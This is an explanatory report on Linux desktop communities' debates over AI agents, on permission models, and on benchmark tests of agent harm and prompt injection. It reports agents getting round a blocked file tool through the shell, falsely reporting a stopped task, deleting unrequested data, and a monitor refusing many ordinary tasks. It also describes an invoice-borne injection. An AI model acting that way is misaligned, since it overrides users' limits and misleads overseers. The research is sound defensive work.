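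Spaleta, who lives in a part of Virginia with many data centres, agreed in Fedora's thread that their use of power and water was a real concern and that the current path was unsustainable. But Spaleta doubted that telling people to stop would work, and hoped that more ethical local models would draw them away from the large services. A KDE user had already rejected that kind of argument, saying that people use small models to legitimise the harmful ones. Running a model at home avoids sending requests to a data centre, but the company has already used energy to train the model, and measurements cannot settle whether using it encourages the company to train another.

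Users also object to how developers trained the models. One Ubuntu user hoped that Canonical would accept only models trained on "ethically-sourced, open, and opt-in" data. Another replied that a 2019 European directive allows companies to mine text and data unless the owners of the work object, and that the community had no agreed definition of ethical sourcing. The legal point does not address the objection that companies should ask first. Canonical's promise to weigh licence terms doesn't address it either, because a model's licence may not show whose work was used to train it.

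Another request in the thread was for the model selection screen to show what data each model's developers had used, how they had trained it and which topics they had blocked. Hidden biases could matter even in a feature that looks harmless, such as a daily news summary. Canonical could publish only what its suppliers disclose.

### The dispute over a kill switch

The best-known argument in the Ubuntu thread began when a user who welcomed some uses of AI asked whether people would be able to disable it wherever they did not want it. Seager replied that a "global AI killswitch" would be very complex to do "honestly", because people get software on Ubuntu in so many ways. Many people objected to this answer. One wrote that "the bare minimum" was an easy switch in both the installer and the settings, and others pointed out that Firefox already had one.

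Another user proposed a three-position switch that would disable all AI, allow only models running on the computer, or also allow a remote service the user had chosen. This would deal well with the privacy objection but do little to prevent destructive actions, because dictation and an agent that deletes files could both run on a local model. Allowing dictation while blocking such an agent would require a fourth position that let AI produce text but not change the system.

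Seager then described removing the snaps that contain Canonical's AI features as "a sort of kill switch". One supporter of a real switch explained in Canonical's thread that it was mainly for non-technical people who wanted no AI on their computers, and that it did not need to cover containers, the isolated environments where more expert users run extra software. Another participant predicted that critics would say such a switch was not really global and accuse Canonical of malicious design.

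A switch that turned off all AI in Ubuntu would first need a definition of AI. KDE's photo manager recognises faces and its screenshot tool reads text in images, and many people who dislike chatbots don't object to either. The system would then have to find every program that met the definition, including those that users had installed from outside Ubuntu's own collection. It would also have to enforce the choice. Applications could ignore a setting that Ubuntu published for them to check, and blocking known AI services on the network would miss new ones and might break websites that use them for something minor. A switch is easier to build in Firefox because Mozilla controls the features it turns off.

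Removing packages is easier to do honestly, but it also requires work. Canonical has to keep every AI feature in a package that the rest of the desktop doesn't depend on. Users have to know which packages those are, and updates must not reinstall them. If several features share a model, removing the model disables them all, perhaps including a speech tool that somebody depends on. Removing only one of the features leaves a model of several gigabytes on the disk. One forum member suggested a settings panel listing each installed model with the features that use it, so that people could see what each removal would affect.

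The two sides disagreed less than it seemed. Seager's argument works against a button labelled "Turn off all AI", but not against one labelled "Turn off Ubuntu's AI features", which could disable or remove the snaps that Canonical supplies. The label would have to make clear that the button doesn't affect a separately installed coding agent. The button would still be much more useful than a list of packages to someone who doesn't know what a snap is.

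### KDE's middle position

Many KDE users and contributors accept AI in an optional application or plugin but not in the desktop's core components. This view dates back to at least December 2023, when Ernst (2023), in *Interest in building an LLM frontend for KDE*, agreed with another participant that developers were free to write such an application but that KDE as an organisation should "steer clear". The reasons given were that any official position would upset many users and that the companies behind the big models had taken people's work without consent. Ernst also worried that directing users to those companies would give the companies more power to manipulate people.

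Replies to the KRunner proposal in *Feature Request* were similar. "Feel free to make your own extension," one participant wrote, adding that AI in KDE's own code "would just ruin our image". Another suggested asking the developers of two existing chat applications, Alpaka and KAIChat, about connecting KRunner to one of them. Only people who had chosen that application would then see its results. One user said that AI in core projects would be a reason to abandon KDE, but had no objection to extensions.

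One commenter in the earlier KDE thread would accept AI only if it met a real need, did something that ordinary code could not, ran locally, did one job and was absent by default. A dictation program might meet these conditions, but few of the agents in Canonical's or Microsoft's plans would, because their appeal is that they can do many jobs.

A plugin can control the desktop only through functions that the desktop offers, such as a command to close a window or list open files. A participant in the discussion of Gravier's proposal suggested that KDE could offer more of these functions without shipping an assistant. They would also help people who write ordinary scripts. But an optional agent that uses them can do as much damage as a built-in one. Making the agent optional lets people choose whether to have one, but KDE still has to decide how much power it should get.

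Penner (2025), in *Disallow or discourage use of "AI" tools (Christoph Cullmann)*, quotes Ernst's later suggestion to go further and promote Plasma as "free of AI", even if this was not fully true. The main appeal was a clear public message in line with KDE Eco. A participant in the same discussion warned that a full anti-AI stance would force developers to remove optional AI support from their applications, and thought that most people who call themselves anti-AI really object to training on unlicensed work.

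In September 2026, *What would it take?* (Brucherseifer and Mühlig, 2026), a talk at KDE's annual conference, Akademy, proposed a desktop that would treat AI as infrastructure. An encrypted file would hold a small model of the user, and Plasma would use it to assemble a suitable workspace for each activity. The KDE developer Nate Graham writes in *KDE and AI, and you, and me* (2026) that the talk reportedly got a "fairly chilly" reception. He adds that the speakers had been important to KDE in past decades but had made no other recent contributions, and that people alarmed by the idea could safely ignore it. This is one developer's judgement on a personal blog, though it fits what most participants in the threads said they wanted.

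### What supporters use it for

The clearest case for agents comes from people who already use them. A network engineer in *KDE support for Compute Use by AI Agents?* has more than 25 years of experience but is not a software developer. The engineer has used coding agents to track down wasted disk space, fix faults in a terminal program and write new widgets for the KDE desktop. Agents have also helped move network settings between different vendors' equipment, which used to be slow manual work. The engineer concludes, "I'll take the help," while accepting that AI uses a lot of energy and has driven up memory prices.

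This is good evidence that agents can give a capable person new abilities, but weaker evidence about beginners, who could not tell a sensible command from a harmful one. The engineer's habits also show how caution can fade. After advising others to use a sandbox, the engineer admits to feeling fairly comfortable without one when an agent needs to see the whole file system to diagnose a problem.

Other supporters wanted much smaller features. One Ubuntu user missed the Mac's background blur and noise removal on video calls. Another suggested a utility to rename files like "New File (2)" based on their contents. A third had been reluctant to use AI but now found certain tasks much easier, and had used it to translate the forum post. In *Feature Request*, even a participant who insisted on user choice wanted a better synthetic voice for accessibility. Of these requests, only the renaming tool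 would change files, and it could ask before each change.

A common reply to critics was "no one is forcing you to use it". For an application that people install themselves, this addresses most worries about their own files, but not objections to energy use or training data, which concern harm to other people.

### What threads and polls can measure

Forum threads reveal what people worry about, but they are a poor measure of how many share a worry, because only those who care enough to write are heard. In the earlier KDE thread, the first reply to a question about AI plans was "Well over half of us hope not." The reply received eight likes, but its estimate was not based on a count.

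Likes are also weak evidence of what users think, because the opening post of a thread gets the most readers, the same person can like posts on both sides, and people may like a post for its politeness as much as because they agree with it. Seager's original post had 46 likes, more than any of the early replies. One reply rejecting commercial AI altogether had 20, and one from a disappointed longtime user had 18. Some posts fit ITPro's judgment that the reaction was "mostly positive", if apprehensive, and some fit a report by The Verge, shared by Slashdot, that focused on requests for a kill switch.

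Outsiders and moderators also affect what a thread contains. Ubuntu's moderators limited how often people could post after what they called a large number of low-quality messages. At KDE, Graham tried to write stricter rules for contributions made with AI, and somebody outside the project set up a website to press for a complete ban. Graham recognised only one of the people who signed it. In Fedora's thread, a participant in the Council's work complained that objectors seemed to have contacted its members only after they had voted, so silence before a decision doesn't prove consent. A promise to leave Ubuntu shows that someone is angry, but the threads can't show whether people actually leave.

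Polls that anyone can join can also be unrepresentative. A participant in the Ubuntu thread held up the search company DuckDuckGo as an example for Canonical. By this account, the company asked its users about AI in its search pages, got a strong response and offered a version without AI. The poll reached people who had already chosen DuckDuckGo and then chose to vote, so it does not represent computer users in general. Another participant in the thread gave "no AI" as the reason for using DuckDuckGo, which shows how such a sample can lean towards one answer before the voting starts. The poll was also about search, and people's views on AI summaries may differ from their views on letting a program fix a printer or move their files.

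To determine how many people want agents on their desktops, a survey would need a random sample of desktop users, including those who never visit a forum. It would also need specific questions, because people would probably answer "Would you let an AI find a file?" very differently from "Would you let an AI delete files without asking?" A general question about whether people like AI would not measure their support for either action.

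Even a perfect survey would show only what people want. Testing can establish the facts that some of the objections depend on, but most also involve a judgement.

| Objection | What evidence could show | What it could not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable behaviour | How often an agent acts differently on the same task | How much variation is acceptable |
| Destructive actions | How often agents lose data, and whether users can recover it | Whether the time saved is worth the risk |
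| Loss of control | Whether users can see, stop and reverse what an agent does | Whether they want a computer to act for them at all |
| Privacy | What a program stores and sends | Whether to trust a company's future decisions |
| Features on by default | How many people notice and change the setting | Whether AI should need consent that other software does not |
| Resource use and energy | How much memory and power a feature uses | Whether its benefits justify the cost |
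| Training data | Whose work developers used, and whether a court finds it lawful | Whether they should have asked first |
| Linux as a refuge | Whether users leave after a project adds AI | Whether the project owes them a desktop without it |

The Fedora user who found AI too error-prone for now might accept an agent that did well in such tests, but the Ubuntu user who doesn't want "any so-called AI" in life in general would probably reject even a reliable one.

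## Why an agent's access to the system differs from a program's

An agent could behave unpredictably and still do little harm if the desktop kept it within narrow limits. Desktop permissions mostly don't do this, because their designers had in mind programs that a person starts for a purpose and whose code fixes what they can do.

*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a proposed operating system for agents, names three things that normally keep an application within bounds: what the user does with it, the program's own logic, and the system's permissions. A photo viewer typically runs under an account that could delete every document in the user's home folder, but its code has no function for doing so, so the permissions hardly matter. With an agent, the user gives an instruction and the model chooses the steps. That weakens the first two limits and leaves permissions as the main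 one, which nobody designed them to be.

An agent's steps can also change from one run to the next. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, give the example of skills, which are written instructions for doing a job. The model reads a skill and picks tool calls at run time, so the same skill, though it looks like a script, can lead to different calls when the context, the model or the task changes. Anyone who knows a little programming can read a ten-line script that sorts files by type, try it on a copy of a folder and expect the same behaviour tomorrow. A successful trial with an agent is weaker evidence of how it will behave next week, when the folder will contain other files.

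### "Tidy my Downloads folder"

Someone who types "tidy my Downloads folder" to an agent that can run commands probably wants installers, pictures and PDFs sorted into separate subfolders, and perhaps the obvious duplicates removed. Without a sandbox, the agent can do anything the person's account can do.

| | What the user meant | What the account typically allows | The gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Those in Downloads | Every file the user owns | Documents, photos, other programs' settings |
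| Operations | Sort, perhaps remove duplicates | Read, overwrite, delete permanently | Deleting the only copy of something |
| Network | Nothing | Send data to any address | Uploading a payslip |
| Programs | Nothing beyond moving files | Start almost any program | Running a downloaded installer |
| Duration | Until the folder is tidy | The whole session, or longer | Changes made after the user has stopped watching |

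An agent has ambient authority, which *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares this to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone allowed through. Unix and Linux file permissions work this way. When a program asks the kernel for a file, the request doesn't show which task it belongs to, so the kernel checks only the account and treats an old installer in Downloads and a thesis in Documents alike.

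Miller and colleagues instead favour capabilities, tokens that each identify a resource and carry permission to use it. An agent whose only capability was for the Downloads folder could not open the thesis.

An agent confined to one folder could still do damage there. A scanned lease called "scan0043.pdf", untouched for two years, looks like clutter, and deleting it is reasonable unless it is the only copy. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes this as a risk of authorization, not capability. Users rarely list what is off-limits, so even an agent that is good at sorting files has to infer the limits, and it can finish the job while doing something the user never approved.

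### Instructions inside the files

The lease could disappear without anyone trying to mislead the agent. A second danger comes from other people, and security engineers knew about it long before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. A compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can run, recorded usage statistics in its own directory, so it had permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it, losing the billing information.

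Norm Hardy's paper "The Confused Deputy" describes a compiler that had authority from two sources, its user and its own licence to write in a particular directory, but could not indicate which one it was using. Hardy called it a confused deputy, meaning a program tricked into using its own powers for someone else. An AI agent with access to the Downloads folder can be tricked in the same way. Suppose a stranger's PDF invoice contains a prompt injection that asks for the user's tax records. The stranger has no access to those records, but the agent does. If the agent obeys, it uses the user's authority on the stranger's behalf.

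The compiler's developers could fix it by making it specify, for each write, whose authority it was using. Language models are harder to fix, David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A model predicts the next piece of text from everything before it, with no enforced boundary between instructions and data. David C therefore calls models an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection. Training and filters can make prompt injection less frequent, but David C considers safeguards outside the model that restrict what it can do more important.

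David C cites a simple and appealing rule that a model processing information from some party should have only that party's privileges. Nearly everything in a Downloads folder came from somebody else, so if the rule were applied strictly, an agent that opened the files would lose the right to move them. It might still sort them by size and date without opening them.

### Task intent and resource permissions

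Several papers from 2026 describe the gap in the table as a mismatch between what people authorise and what computers can check. In Zhao and colleagues' terms, users authorise "task intent" while operating systems expose "resource primitives", basic operations such as opening a file or a network connection. A user may ask an agent only to organise a project's results and write a summary, but the agent's process can often also use the network and start other programs. Approving operations one at a time doesn't close the gap, because an agent allowed to read internal data and write reports can leak the data through a report.

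*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an "authorization envelope" that a computer could check instead. It records the operations, objects, recipients and time window that a task allows, and how far the agent may delegate the task. For the Downloads folder, the envelope might permit listing and moving files within that folder for ten minutes, with no recipients and no delegation. That would block nearly everything in the last column of the table. The agent couldn't delete the lease, but it could still move it somewhere its owner wouldn't look.

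*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that permission to read a document need not include permission to transmit it, and that using a remote service requires permission to disclose the input. If the agent's model runs on a company's server, an agent that opens a payslip to decide where to file it sends the contents to that company. A user who agreed to let the agent "read the folder" may not have realised this.

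Someone also has to specify what the agent may do. In the design by Zhao and colleagues, an agent must submit a list of what it needs, called a manifest, before it starts. The system then creates an environment that contains only the listed functions. Their security analysis assumes that manifests come from trusted management, but a home user supplies only a four-word request. If the model turns that request into a manifest, the system will enforce any misunderstanding the manifest contains. The manifest would still help against instructions in a stranger's invoice if the system locks it before the agent opens any files, because text in a file could not then expand the agent's permissions.

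A better model might misunderstand its user less often. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) defines intent alignment as the goal of having an agent's actions follow the user's goals and values, and separates it from permissions, which the system enforces. The two are complementary, because an agent that nearly always understands its user still needs a limit for when it doesn't.

### Agents that already resemble operating systems

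Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ring-0 by Default* that today's coding agents already hold the position of an operating system, without its protections. The title refers to a processor's most privileged mode, which normally belongs to the kernel. Their three criteria are that an operating system shares the machine's resources among several activities, controls the interface through which programs reach those resources, and keeps information that affects later sessions. A chatbot meets none of these criteria, but five widely used agents, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, meet all three.

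The researchers then looked in agents for 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. Only 11 had a counterpart that worked in essentially the same way, and 65 had none. Most of the missing ones were protections, such as separate privilege levels, limits on resource use, and logs that a program cannot alter to hide what it did. Another 26 mechanisms existed in a weakened form that depended on the model following instructions or on a check that the agent could bypass.

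An agent can get round a check on one tool by using another. In one experiment, Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the assigned folder, even in the most permissive mode. In all five runs with a real model, the agent wrote the file outside the folder through the command line, four times after the file tool had blocked it. In another experiment, Claude Code reported that it had stopped a background task, but the process was still running.

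Li and colleagues judge defences by an old standard for the part of a system that controls access. Every request must pass through that part, the programs it governs must not be able to change it, and it must be simple enough to verify. An instruction such as "Don't delete anything" in a prompt fails all three requirements. The model receives that instruction in the same input as the material it is working on, which could include an invoice containing text that contradicts it.

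The comparison with ring 0 is exaggerated in one respect, because an agent has only its user's authority, not the kernel's. On a home computer, that authority still covers the user's photos and documents. The evidence also has gaps. Li and colleagues based 84 of the verdicts on their own analysis of documentation and design. They ran their experiments on three command-line agents with one model and no person present, and excluded agents that operate a graphical desktop.

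The model's behaviour sometimes made up for a missing protection. When another program changed a file the agent was editing, the agent preserved the change in all 99 valid runs, either by rereading the file or by adding to the end of it. A missing protection therefore need not cause frequent accidents, but nothing else will prevent an accident if the model makes a mistake.

### How rare errors add up

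Even a very low error rate can affect many people if an agent acts often enough. Let p be the probability that a single action is destructive, meaning that it damages something and the user can't easily undo it. If p is the same for every action and the actions are independent, the probability of at least one destructive action in n actions is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If one action has a chance p of doing such damage, the chance that none of n actions does is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance that at least one does is P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent that takes 50 actions a day takes 18,250 in a year. The values of p below are illustrative, though controlled tests have measured some real failure rates.

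| Chance that one action is destructive (p) | Users with at least one in a year (P) | Destructive actions per 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.8% | 18 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 17% | about 180 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 84% | about 1,800 |

Even if only one in 10,000 of an agent's actions were destructive, 84% of its users would lose something within a year. To keep that share below 1%, the rate would have to be under about one in 1.8 million. Such a low rate is hard to demonstrate. Under the same assumptions, a tester would need about three million actions without a destructive one to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in a million.

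The result depends heavily on what counts as an action. Many tool calls only read a file or take a screenshot. If one call in ten changes anything, and the one-in-ten-thousand rate applies only to those calls, the share of users affected falls from 84% to about 17%.

Errors also probably cluster around certain users and situations rather than occurring independently. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports a test on harmless tasks in which Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1% when researchers removed the sentence stating what the agent was authorised to do. Most unrequested actions may not be destructive, but the result suggests that people who give vague instructions face more risk than others. Clustering reduces the number of people affected but increases the losses for each. If the average rate is still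 one in ten thousand but all the errors fall on a tenth of the users, about 10% of users lose something instead of 84%, and each of them would suffer about 18 losses a year if they kept using the agent.

Reversibility matters as much as accuracy. If an agent makes a damaging mistake in one action out of ten thousand, but the user can undo 99% of those mistakes, the rate of lasting damage drops to one in a million actions and the share of users affected drops from 84% to 1.8%. Making the model a hundred times more accurate would have the same effect. A desktop can make deletions reversible by moving files to the trash, but it can't recall an email. Li and colleagues note that one task often includes both reversible and irreversible steps, and that agents can't roll back the whole task if it fails halfway.

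### Signal's argument about private messages

An agent can also do harm without changing any files. Signal, a messaging app, uses end-to-end encryption, so only the devices of the people in a conversation can decrypt its messages. Its developers argue that an agent built into the operating system can bypass this protection. jlund (2025) warned in *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* that such agents could break "the blood-brain barrier between applications and operating systems".

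A person can read a message only if the device displays it unencrypted. In their December 2025 talk *AI Agent, AI Spy*, Tiwari and Whittaker explain that a system that captures the screen before encryption or after decryption gets the text without having to break the encryption. The messaging app depends on the operating system to draw its window, so it can do little to prevent this. The capture also exposes the other people in the conversation, who never agreed to use an agent.

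In November 2026, Signal announced that it would block screen capture by the AI built into iOS 27 and, on Android, by assistants it could detect reading the screen. It had already done something similar on Windows with a setting meant to stop people copying films. *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents* (Klosowski, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, calls the new block a useful barrier. *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy* (Whittaker, 2026) admits that the block doesn't stop an agent from retrieving content through the file system, and that Signal cannot yet offer it on macOS. Whittaker wants system makers to give every app a simple way to opt out of AI access and to document what their agents read. Google and Apple are discussing the matter with Signal.

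Blocking the screen stops users from taking their own screenshots and, as jlund acknowledges, may interfere with screen readers and magnifiers. Whittaker also objects to outside agents using accessibility permissions as a "skeleton key" to other apps. But an app that hid its text from the accessibility tree to keep agents out would also shut out blind users.

End-to-end encryption never protected messages from malicious software on the device. The operating system now supplies such software's access to messages as a feature, so even a careful user with no malware can be exposed. This argument is weaker against narrower agents. The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’* summarises Whittaker's case as being about agents that need near-total access to a person's digital life. An agent that tidies the Downloads folder needs access only to that folder,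 and if confined to it would never see a chat.

Running the model locally, as Canonical plans to do by default, keeps the messages from going to a remote model but doesn't stop the agent from reading them. jlund similarly notes that a local model with the right permissions could scan a user's documents to build an advertising profile.

### People make mistakes too

People also delete the wrong folder and paste commands from forums without understanding them. Hardy's billing file was lost through an ordinary program and a file name that a person had supplied. By the same formula, someone who took 50 actions a day and made an irreversible mistake in one of every ten thousand would face the same 84% risk. An agent should therefore be compared with its user doing the same job without it. A beginner who would otherwise run an unknown script to repair the Wi-Fi might be safer with an agent that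 reads the error messages first.

An agent can be riskier than a copied script or a person doing the same task by hand. A script on a forum is the same for everyone who copies it, so earlier users may have found its faults and posted a warning, whereas an agent may write a new command that nobody has tried. Someone sorting a folder by hand may recognise an important document, such as a lease, and can stop at the first surprise, but an agent may have moved hundreds of files before anyone looks. An agent may also obey an instruction written in a file it reads, such as an invoice. Strangers can trick people too, but an ordinary sorting script will not follow instructions in the files it sorts.

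Another reply extends Seager's argument about servers. Businesses already restrict and log what human operators do, and could hold agents to the same limits. Pirch and colleagues apply this thinking by treating the model as an untrusted user and the software around it as the kernel. They studied OpenClaw, a popular agent that people run on their own machines, and three similar agents. All four mixed trusted and untrusted text in the model's input, and several protections failed even against modest attacks. The researchers concluded that some abilities remain insecure by design, but that established operating-system techniques can reduce many of the weaknesses. This is a good answer to the claim that agents can't be controlled, but it doesn't support running one with all the powers of the user's account.

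Agents may be easier to restrict than employees. Security engineers have wanted to limit permissions to the task at hand since at least 1975, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026). Companies settled for permissions based on job roles because nobody could reissue them for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions when it assigns the job. An agent can't misuse a password it never received, however capable it is. But the method also relies on an organisation's roles and policies, which home computers seldom have. From the request "Tidy my Downloads folder", software can tell that the agent needs access to one folder, but not whether the agent may delete a document such as a lease.

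## What controlled tests have measured

Researchers can test how often an agent would delete a document such as a lease. They give the agent a task on a desktop in a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running on a real one, and then inspect what it changed. If the agent damages the system, they restore a saved copy and start again. Early tests mostly measured whether agents could finish ordinary tasks, while later ones also measure what else agents do along the way.

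### OSWorld and the skill of current agents

Much of this research uses *OSWorld* (2024), a benchmark, or standard set of tasks. It has 369 tasks in web and desktop applications, including some that involve handling files or moving between several programs. Most run on Ubuntu and a few on Windows. According to *AgentStore* (2024), the tasks came from the benchmark's developers and from forums, tutorials and guides, so many resemble things people have asked how to do. *Windows Agent Arena* (2024) uses the same framework for another 154 tasks on Windows.

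Each OSWorld task has a file that sets out the instruction, the computer's starting state and the scoring method. Once the agent stops, a script written for that task checks the result, such as the contents of a saved spreadsheet. Because the script checks only what its author thought to include, an agent that sorts the spreadsheet correctly but also deletes an unrelated folder can still get full marks.

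The best agents now complete most of these tasks. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) measured a success rate of 70.6% for the leading model tested. OpenAI's September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a later version, at roughly 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced successors with better computer use. Scores on the two versions of OSWorld are not directly comparable, but on each version a leading agent failed more than a quarter of the time.

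An OSWorld score is also weaker evidence than it seems of how well an agent would work on a home computer, because each task starts from the same state every time and the same clicks usually have the same results. D'Oro and colleagues recorded the clicks and keystrokes from their model's successful runs, then wrote a script of about 1 MB that repeated them without receiving an image of the screen. The script scored 71.1%, slightly more than the model. The researchers also built DigiWorld, a set of 15 simulated mobile applications in which the data, colours and opening screen vary. On DigiWorld, the script scored 6.9% and the model 45.7%.

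This shows that OSWorld would not reveal memorisation, not that the model had memorised it. D'Oro and colleagues accept that the tasks test real abilities. But the contents of a person's Downloads folder keep changing, so a test with varied starting states is a better guide to how an agent would cope with it.

### Harm from ordinary requests

A skilled agent can still do damage. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when a user's request is innocent but carrying it out causes harm. Their benchmark, OS-Blind, appeared in April and consists of 300 tasks that two experts wrote by hand for an Ubuntu 22.04 desktop based on OSWorld.

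In some tasks the danger is already on the screen, such as a fake login page or a misleading pop-up. In others the computer looks normal and the agent causes the harm, as when a user asks it to forward a document that happens to contain passwords. For most tasks the researchers counted only actual harm, such as typing the user's details into a fake bank page, and not merely opening the page.

The researchers tested six openly available computer-use models from the EvoCUA, OpenCUA and UI-TARS families, along with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and three systems that divide the work among several models. Each agent worked from screenshots and had a step limit, typically 15 or 20. For 250 of the tasks, GPT-4o judged the agent's conduct against a written description of what would count as harm. Its verdicts on Sonnet agreed closely with those of human experts, at 0.945 on a scale where 1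 is perfect agreement. For the 50 pop-up tasks, the researchers checked where the agent had clicked.

The six open models did harm on more than 90% of the tasks and never explicitly refused one. Sonnet did harm on 73% and Opus on 48%.

| Kind of harm | Tasks | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving passwords to fake sites | 64 | 75% | 58% |
| Using risky financial sites | 20 | 75% | 80% |
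| Engaging with illegal content | 25 | 84% | 48% |
| Trusting deceptive pop-ups | 50 | 94% | 44% |
| Leaking private data | 25 | 92% | 44% |
| Installing malicious software | 32 | 50% | 28% |
| Sabotaging the system | 14 | 43% | 21% |
| Running code planted in a project | 13 | 77% | 69% |
| Fraud and forgery | 19 | 42% | 32% |
| Deceptive agreements | 13 | 77% | 62% |
| Misinformation | 13 | 46% | 23% |
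| Harassment | 12 | 75% | 67% |

These rates are high partly because each agent tried each task three times, and one harmful run was enough for the task to count. Opus did harm at least once on 144 tasks and in all three runs on 89, so its rate for a single attempt must be between 36% and 42%. That is still far too high for an agent to work unattended among such hazards.

The categories also cover much more than the accidents that desktop users fear. In one task, Opus recognised that a site offered sports betting and still wrote the strategy guide the user wanted, which some people would consider acceptable help. The system sabotage tasks are closer to what those users fear, but there are only 14 of them. Opus did harm on three, or 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 48%.

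Ding and colleagues also read the run records to see why the Claude models failed. In the code tasks, both models trusted a project's introductory notes and ran its setup scripts without reading them first. Sometimes a model read the harmful material and carried on anyway. Opus, for example, copied an abusive message word for word and sent it, apparently treating the delivery of a message as neutral. Opus, the stronger model, was better at spotting disguises. It often worked out that pop-ups imitating system dialogs were fake, while Sonnet often took them for genuine.

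When Claude models refused a task, they almost always did so at the first step, and they seldom reconsidered once they had begun. This is a particular weakness on a desktop, where an agent may find a reason to stop only after it has opened dozens of files.

The rate was worse when two models divided the work, rising from 73% with Sonnet alone to 92.7% when GPT-5 planned the job and Sonnet operated the screen. GPT-5 gave Sonnet small steps, such as typing a name or pressing a button, and each looked harmless without the original request.

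The defences helped unevenly. The test was hard because it used 50 tasks that had defeated Opus in all three runs. An added instruction to look for harmful actions and refuse them cut Opus's rate from 100% to 50% and Sonnet's from 98% to 84%, but made no difference to EvoCUA-8B, one of the open models. MirrorGuard, a separate system that monitors the agent's reasoning and the screen at each step, cut EvoCUA-8B's rate from 100% to 24%. But it also refused 17 of 36 ordinary OSWorld tasks, nearly half.

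### Files and settings that nobody mentioned

Most of the dangers in OS-Blind involve a deceptive site, a harmful message or a leak, and the lease involves none of these. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tests accidents more like the lease. The researchers chose 40 OSWorld tasks that their agent could already complete and made 45 variants by changing what was on the computer but not the instruction. In one, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history. The researchers added other sites to the browsing history, so the agent could delete only the YouTube entries or take a shortcut and delete more.

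The agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed all 45 tasks by OSWorld's original standard. In 17 of them (37.8%), it also broke one of the added safety conditions, which the original scoring didn't check, for instance by altering something it should have left alone. It did worst on tasks that risked overwriting or deleting data. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 52%, though even 25% would be a serious failure rate. D'Oro and colleagues warn that simple intervals like this one tend to be too narrow, because tasks in the same application resemble one another.

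Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan then added a guardrail, a second model that judged each action before the agent could carry it out. If the guardrail blocked an action, the agent could propose up to two alternatives. The guardrail reduced unsafe completions only from 17 to 15. It turned one unsafe run into a safe one and halted another unsafe run, but it also halted a run that had ended safely without the guardrail.

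The same guardrail, based on Gemini 3 Pro Preview, did much better when tested on separate actions. It classified 79.9% of 324 actions correctly, including every action from ordinary OSWorld runs but only half of those from the altered tasks. Deleting one more entry from a history looks like progress on the task, so a model has to notice which entry is being deleted. A tired person approving an agent's actions one by one would face the same difficulty.

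### Older tests of misuse and planted instructions

Tests from 2025 focused on more obvious threats. OS-Harm, a set of 150 tasks by Kuntz and colleagues, covers deliberate misuse, prompt injection, and mistakes a model makes during a harmless task. Ding and colleagues ran it on newer models and found harm on 9.0% of tasks with Sonnet 4.5 and 9.3% with Opus 4.5.

Those figures are far below the 73% and 48% that the same two models scored on OS-Blind, probably because models refuse openly harmful requests at once. When Ding and colleagues rewrote their innocent instructions to state the harmful aim, the rate of harm fell substantially. The OS-Harm figures also average three different risks, so a low average could include a high rate of honest mistakes, the risk that matters most to people who don't want to misuse an agent.

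The low scores also do not mean that developers have solved prompt injection. Ding and colleagues also used 216 tasks from VPI-Bench, which puts the hostile instructions on the screen the agent sees. The attacks succeeded on 65.3% of tasks against Sonnet and 44.3% against Opus.

An injection may start on a web page and end with a change to the user's files, but most earlier test environments simulated either the web or the desktop. *RedTeamCUA* (2025) joined an OSWorld desktop to isolated copies of web platforms. The researchers could then plant text on a web platform, let the agent carry on with its task, and check for harm on the desktop without endangering any real site. A desktop agent is in this situation when it reads a forum post about a Wi-Fi fault and then opens a terminal.

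Resistance to injection varies widely between models. The security company Gray Swan tests it as one of 17 benchmarks. The newest Gemini models were among the strongest, while attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had a success rate of 94.3% over 15 attempts, according to the news report *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). The test isn't specific to desktops, but it suggests that no single figure describes how vulnerable AI agents are.

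### Whether an agent does the same thing twice

Researchers can measure whether agents are as unpredictable as some users say, but not with an average success rate. An agent that scores 70% may always complete the same 70% of tasks, or it may have a 70% chance of completing each one. People could learn which tasks to give the agent only if it always failed at the same ones.

If an agent completes a job nine times in ten and the runs are independent, it has a 99.99% chance of succeeding at least once in four runs but only a 66% chance of succeeding in all four. Developers often report pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k runs. D'Oro and colleagues object to using this measure for agents that operate a computer. A model that writes code can produce ten drafts and discard nine, but an agent's failed attempt has already changed the machine.

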